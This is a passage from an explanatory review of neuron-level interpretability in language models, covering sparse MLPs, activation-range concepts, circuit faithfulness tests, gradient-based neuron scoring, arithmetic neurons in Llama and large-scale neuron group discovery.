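| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The third row shows that extra width alone accounts for little of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

This test is better at finding second meanings than a list of top examples, because it draws the active contexts in proportion to their activation. The neuron that responds to X and Y would get the label "X" from its top contexts, but about three quarters of the active test contexts would show Y. It would score about 0.63, close to the average for the ordinary model with the same loss. A score of 0.866 therefore suggests that most neurons in the sparse model have one main meaning, though there may be exceptions.

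Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller, ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. They used average activations to estimate how strongly each neuron in the smaller MLP was associated with each sparse neuron. About 20 neurons in the smaller MLP accounted for 80 per cent of a sparse neuron's association, while each neuron in the smaller MLP had 80 per cent of its association with about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the smaller MLP was associated with sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

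The smaller MLP's weights are consistent with this. Korznikov and colleagues predicted the weight vector of each of its neurons by averaging those of the associated sparse neurons. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the real vectors, compared with 0.15 when the associations were shuffled. This is good evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in a model of natural language. But the smaller MLP was trained only to imitate a network eight times as wide, which forced it to compress, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary language model is a compressed version of some larger sparse one.

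However, the sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the ordinary one to reach a similar loss. The meanings it represents are also limited to those that occur in simple stories, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether the approach works for larger models.

### Different meanings at different activations

Another response keeps the ordinary neurons but gives up the idea that each needs a single label. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assign concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation. If the neuron has the average μ and standard deviation σ on texts with a concept, the concept's range is

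[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where τ determines the width. For the neuron that responds to X and Y, with σ = 1 for each and τ = 2.5, this gives 7.5 to 12.5 for X and 0.5 to 5.5 for Y. To suppress X, one would alter the neuron only when its activation is in the upper range, which leaves Y intact.

Haider and colleagues studied how neurons respond to concepts, such as the topic of a news article, in models including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. For most neurons, the activations for each topic followed a roughly normal distribution. In the neurons most relevant to a topic, these distributions overlapped only partly. When removing a topic, altering neurons only within that topic's activation range did less harm to other topics than altering them at every activation, by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in Llama.

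The neurons that Haider and colleagues identify as polysemantic may not be so in the usual sense. Their definition includes any neuron that is among the 30 per cent most active for more than one concept. In GPT-2, more than 60 per cent of the most active neurons for positive film reviews were also among the most active for negative ones. A neuron with a high activation on all text would meet this definition without representing either kind of review. Haider and colleagues also studied the outputs of layers, whose coordinates should mix properties even without superposition.

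The method also can't separate meanings that produce similar activations. If the example neuron had an activation of 10 on both X and Y, no range would distinguish them. Haider and colleagues show a neuron in GPT-2 whose activation distributions overlap completely. They also find substantial overlap throughout the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found most signs of superposition.

### Related meanings that look unrelated

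Some neurons may only seem polysemantic because nobody has noticed what their inputs have in common. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* summarises Cammarata's (2026) essay *Neural networks are already clean* as claiming that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a network generalising recursively across related patterns. On this view, a neuron's apparently separate meanings would be extensions of one another, and it would make sense to study neurons directly instead of replacing them with SAE features.

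Several neurons fit the proposal that the seemingly unrelated things a neuron responds to share a feature. The neuron that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes detects vertical rails. The neuron for paper titles also responds to section headings, which are related. Gurnee and colleagues first identified some neurons as detecting athletes in particular sports, but most of these responded to anything about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

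It is harder to see what "prime factors" has in common with "International Coven". But with enough effort, people can find some connection between almost any two phrases, so a connection noticed afterwards is weak evidence. A better test is to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. If a neuron detects vertical rails, it should respond to prison bars, which were not on the original list, and not to a cradle with solid sides. If its meanings share the neuron only because of superposition, knowing some of them should not help predict the others.

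The two explanations can both be right about different neurons. The smaller MLP of Korznikov and colleagues contains neurons that mix unrelated meanings, and the cause is known in that case. Researchers don't yet know how many neurons in large language models are like these, and how many have a single meaning that people have described too narrowly.

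## Tracing computations through groups of neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can still help produce a particular prediction, such as "are" after "The parents". Researchers can therefore look for the group of neurons that together produce the prediction, without having to interpret each one. Such a group, with the connections between its neurons, is called a circuit.

### Testing whether a group is enough

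Arora and colleagues treat a model's computation as a graph. Its nodes are single components, such as neurons, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another. A circuit is a small part of this graph. A neuron counts as a separate node at each token, so a circuit with 200 nodes may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons.

To test a circuit for subject-verb agreement, they replace the activation of every node outside it with that node's average over a dataset. They then measure m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. (A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.) Let M be the intact model, C the model with only the circuit working, C̄ the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with every node at its average. With m averaged over the test sentences,

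faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and scores them equally when every node is set to its average value. If the circuit alone scores "are" 3.8 points higher, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit still scores "are" 0.4 points higher, the completeness is 0.1.

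Researchers measure both faithfulness and completeness because neurons can be redundant. If two neurons can each produce the full preference alone, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still produces the full preference when the circuit is ablated.

### Scoring neurons with gradients

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Ablating them one at a time would take that many runs of the model for each token. Using gradients takes much less computation, because one backward pass gives the slope of m with respect to every activation. Multiplying a neuron's slope by the change in its activation estimates how much that change affects m.

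The estimate fails when the slope varies. Suppose m rises with a neuron's activation v until v reaches 1 and then stays flat:

m = min(v, 1)

If the neuron has the value 3 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent", changing the subject changes m by 1, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 3 is zero. Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, avoids this by averaging the slope over the whole path from 0 to 3 before multiplying by the change. The slope is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, which gives the correct estimate, 3 × 1/3 = 1. With the ten evenly spaced steps that Arora and colleagues used, the estimate is 0.9, and each step needs its own backward pass.

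RelP (relevance patching) needs only one. It runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if the nonlinear steps were linear around the current input. It treats the attention weights as constants, and also the length by which each normalisation step divides a vector. Llama's MLPs use the function

SiLU(z) = z · s(z), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and RelP treats s(z) as a constant. At z = −1.28 the function has its lowest value, −0.28, so its true slope is zero and an ordinary gradient gives no credit to the neurons that determined z. RelP uses the slope s(z) = 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 is −0.28, exactly the function's output.

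Llama's MLP also multiplies numbers together. It computes

(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h) W_down

so each neuron's activation is the product of a "gate" value and an "up" value. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its slope gives 6 for both, a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication, so each factor gets 3 and the total is right. Arora and colleagues developed this method at the same time as another group, whose name for it they adopted.

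### Two hundred nodes for agreement

Arora and colleagues tested both scoring methods on four kinds of sentence, including "The parents" followed by "are" and "The athlete that the managers like" followed by "does". For each kind, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP neurons were much smaller than those made of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than those made of SAE features.

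With RelP, the difference between MLP neurons and features from SAEs for MLP outputs disappeared, even though RelP also slightly improved the SAE results. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues also tested SAEs for attention outputs and the residual stream. All the SAEs came from Llama Scope, a published collection, and had eight times as many features as there are dimensions in the vectors they decompose. The SAE circuits could include an SAE's reconstruction error as an extra node, so they did not have to consist only of interpretable features.

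The result therefore shows that neurons can do as well as these SAEs on this task, but it doesn't show that they match every kind of learned feature. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models, using a different collection of SAEs.

The templates also make the task easier because every sentence of a given kind has the same structure. A neuron that signals "a verb comes next" therefore has a similar activation on all of them. Replacing that activation with its average does not hurt performance, so the neuron can be left out of the circuit even if the model needs it. The 200 neurons are those that distinguish singular from plural within a template. The measure m also depends only on the two verb forms, so it would not show whether the ablated model still predicts a verb at all.

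To reduce the dependence on matched pairs, Arora and colleagues repeated the scoring with only the original sentences, measuring each activation's effect relative to zero. MLP neurons again gave small circuits, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. But these sentences came from the same templates, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on ordinary text.

Two hundred is far more than the two number units that dominated agreement in the LSTMs, but far fewer than Mueller and colleagues' results for XGLM suggest. They studied the coordinates of layer outputs, which may have made agreement look more widely spread than it is. That can't be the only explanation for the difference, because the studies also used different models and measures.

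A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together, so Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between the top 1,000. If one neuron accounts for a quarter of another's activation, and the second contributes 3 points to the final logit, the connection scores 0.75 points. RelP worked best when it counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another and ignored paths through the MLPs between them. Even so, it took about 100,000 connections among these neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.8, too many for a person to read.

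### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied a task with an intermediate step, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might have memorised the answer, or it might first compute the intermediate answer, Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found signs of this intermediate step in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

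In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely next words. Arora and colleagues used descriptions written earlier by another language model to pick 23 of these neurons by hand and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some fit their group only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds mainly to words ending in "un".

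They multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's new answer. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's first choice in the expected way. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. This would be surprising if the model had simply memorised that questions about Dallas have the answer "Austin".

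However, Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by their descriptions, already knew the categories from the earlier study, and could choose a different multiplier for each group. The experiment shows that the 23 neurons can control separate parts of the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the normal computation goes through them.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on all 50 questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. In most of the questions, this could change the model's top prediction from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

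### Neurons that do arithmetic

Arithmetic makes it easier to describe what the neurons in a circuit do, because researchers can plot a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for four models, focusing on Llama 3 8B. They used short prompts covering the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and kept only those the model answered correctly.

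To score a neuron, they gave it the activation it has on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the probability of the right answer r fell and that of the other prompt's answer r′ rose:

½ { [P*(r′) − P(r′)] / P(r′) + [P(r) − P*(r)] / P*(r) }

where P is the probability before the swap and P* the probability after it. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the score is ½(1 + 0.6) = 0.8. Because both changes are relative, a rise from one in a million to two in a million would count as much as the rise from 0.01 to 0.02.

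Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce the right answers to arithmetic prompts. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether an operand is even, or to its remainder after division by some number. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule, and they say the model uses a "bag of heuristics". A match required an overlap of only 0.6 between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts that fit the rule, so many of these neurons follow their rules only approximately.

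Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other prompts. The model still answered most of the prompts correctly because several rules support each answer. Removing neurons for all the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer for the rules that applied was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

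On prompts the model got wrong, slightly more neurons matched than on prompts it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. The mistakes therefore do not seem to come from too few rules applying.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly mechanism in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model ordinary additions and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" To answer this question, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around the twelve-month cycle.

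They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months generally produced "February", and copying it from the August question into an addition generally produced 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied state contained the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the mistake came from converting the sum to a month.

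To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Tigges and colleagues had used for sentiment, to locate the directions that carry the sum. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors d point largely along these directions:

‖R d‖ / ‖d‖ > 0.4

where R d is the part of the vector that lies along them. For addition, 28 neurons passed. The neurons for months and weekdays were all among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours. Setting the 28 to zero lowered the accuracy of addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting every other MLP neuron in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent.

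The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One can think of each group as a clock with T hours, where T is the interval and the number n has the angle 2πn/T. For 18 + 4, the clocks with 5, 10 and 20 hours all point to 2, and the one with two hours points to "even". The groups with short intervals separate neighbouring numbers. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, some probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

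A neuron can do part of the addition because its activation is the product of a gate value and an up value. In one neuron, the gate value is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up value is large when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between gate and up this way.

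A neuron that responds to every tenth sum fits both the general method of addition that Feucht and colleagues describe and the collection of rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, since those rules include remainders. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to about how Llama adds. They also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues studied larger numbers, four operations and half of the model's layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied addition in a single layer. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with long intervals, because accuracy with the 28 neurons alone fell mainly when both numbers were large. The model may therefore combine the clocks with cruder rules about the size of the result.

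### Finding groups without choosing a task

These studies all began with a chosen task, but *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues, searched for groups of neurons without one. The search covered ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million for behaviours likely to depend on few neurons.

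The method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, score every MLP neuron at the last token by |h ∂log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p the probability of the model's first choice. Keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Count how often each pair of neurons appears together, and compare this with how often they would by chance.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to find groups of neurons that appear together unusually often.
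4. Test each group on new prompts by ablation.

The second step prevents common neurons from looking related just because they are common. If two neurons each appear on 1 per cent of ten million prompts, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together 1,300 times, the count is more than nine standard deviations above chance, so the pair passes the threshold of eight.

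To check the first step, Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found for addition, and 14 of the 15 they had found for weekdays.

The ablation tests measure how much the model's predictions change, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a word's probability in the intact model and q its probability after the ablation, summed over the vocabulary. A divergence of 0 means no change. If the intact model is certain of a word, the divergence is 0.2 when the ablated model gives that word a probability of 0.82, and 0.7 when it gives it 0.50 (with natural logarithms).

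A group explains a prompt, for a certain set of layers, if it passes three tests:

- Removing the group's neurons in those layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Keeping the group and removing the other MLP neurons in those layers changes it by at most 0.2.
- Removing the group and the other MLP neurons together changes it by at least 0.7.

Without the last test, any group would seem sufficient in a layer that has no effect on the prediction. Shilov and colleagues call 17 neurons "always on" because they have high scores on more than 20 per cent of prompts, and leave them in place in the second and third tests.

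### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It includes six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without the group its top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an". Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. When they kept the six, along with four neurons that are always on, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

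Removing almost all the MLP neurons in the six layers, including the group, gave a median of 3.15, lower than the median from removing the group alone. The neurons that remain when only the group is removed therefore seem to push the model towards wrong answers. The group hardly mattered for a few prompts. For instance, the words "to give you an" may be enough to predict "example".

On 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues tried every combination of the six neurons, with the other MLP neurons in those layers already removed apart from the four:

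| Members of the group kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, even the one in layer 14, which produces most of the group's effect on its own. A search that ablated one neuron at a time, like the one that found the LSTM number units, would miss all six. Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

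### How much of the model the groups explain

The groups explain 10.3 per cent of new prompts, but this count is generous because a group only has to pass the tests for one layer, while the rest of the model works normally. The share falls to 8.7 per cent if a group must pass for at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve.

Some of these successes are probably due to chance, since there are thousands of groups to try and several sets of layers for each. In a smaller search, the groups explained 9.9 per cent of prompts. After Shilov and colleagues shuffled the neurons among the groups, without changing any group's size or layers, the groups still explained 2.9 per cent.

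Much of what the groups do is also quite simple. A language model sorted them by function, though some of its labels may be wrong. Of the groups it sorted, 42 per cent complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20 per cent lower the probability of particular words. Only 4 per cent retrieve facts, copy from the text or calculate. Groups that handle grammar make up 3 per cent of the sorted groups but account for 15 per cent of the prompts that the sorted groups explain, because constructions such as "an" before a vowel are so common.

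Small groups may explain more than the 10.3 per cent. The method analyses only the last token, so it misses computations that begin at earlier tokens. It can also miss a group that rarely appears in the data. At each level of detail, the clustering algorithm puts a neuron in only one group, although the neuron may take part in several computations.

### Small circuits made of shared neurons

A small circuit can work even if each of its neurons also does other things, partly because a circuit is specific to a particular task. For example, a neuron that responds to both plurals and chemical formulas indicates only plurals in sentences about parents and athletes.

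Another reason is that, just as three polysemantic neurons could together recognise "social security", several neurons can together produce one effect although each also has others. Suppose three neurons have the output vectors

u + a, u + b and u + c

where u makes words beginning with a vowel more likely, and a, b and c have unrelated effects. The four vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. When all three neurons have an activation of 1, their combined output is 3u + a + b + c, which is three times as strong along u as along any other direction. If a later layer responds only to strengths above 2, it responds only to u. On another text, the first neuron may be active alone or with others that share a, and the later layer then doesn't respond to u at all.

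The neurons in a faithful circuit aren't necessarily dedicated to its task. Nikankin and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation. The 28 neurons in layer 18 serve four tasks, but all four require the same addition, so this isn't polysemanticity in the usual sense. To test whether these neurons have other roles, researchers would also need to examine them on ordinary text. Faithfulness and completeness don't measure damage to other abilities that depend on the same neurons.

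Researchers still disagree about how common it is for a neuron to have several roles. Shilov and colleagues cite *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, as evidence that a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also computes with small sets of neurons. According to Shilov and colleagues' summary, the study uses the smaller circuits around a neuron to work out its role, and the study's short descriptions can predict the neuron's strong activations, but not necessarily its weaker ones.

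Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is about 90 per cent, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that understanding neurons separately can guarantee a complete picture, because they may do something different in combination.
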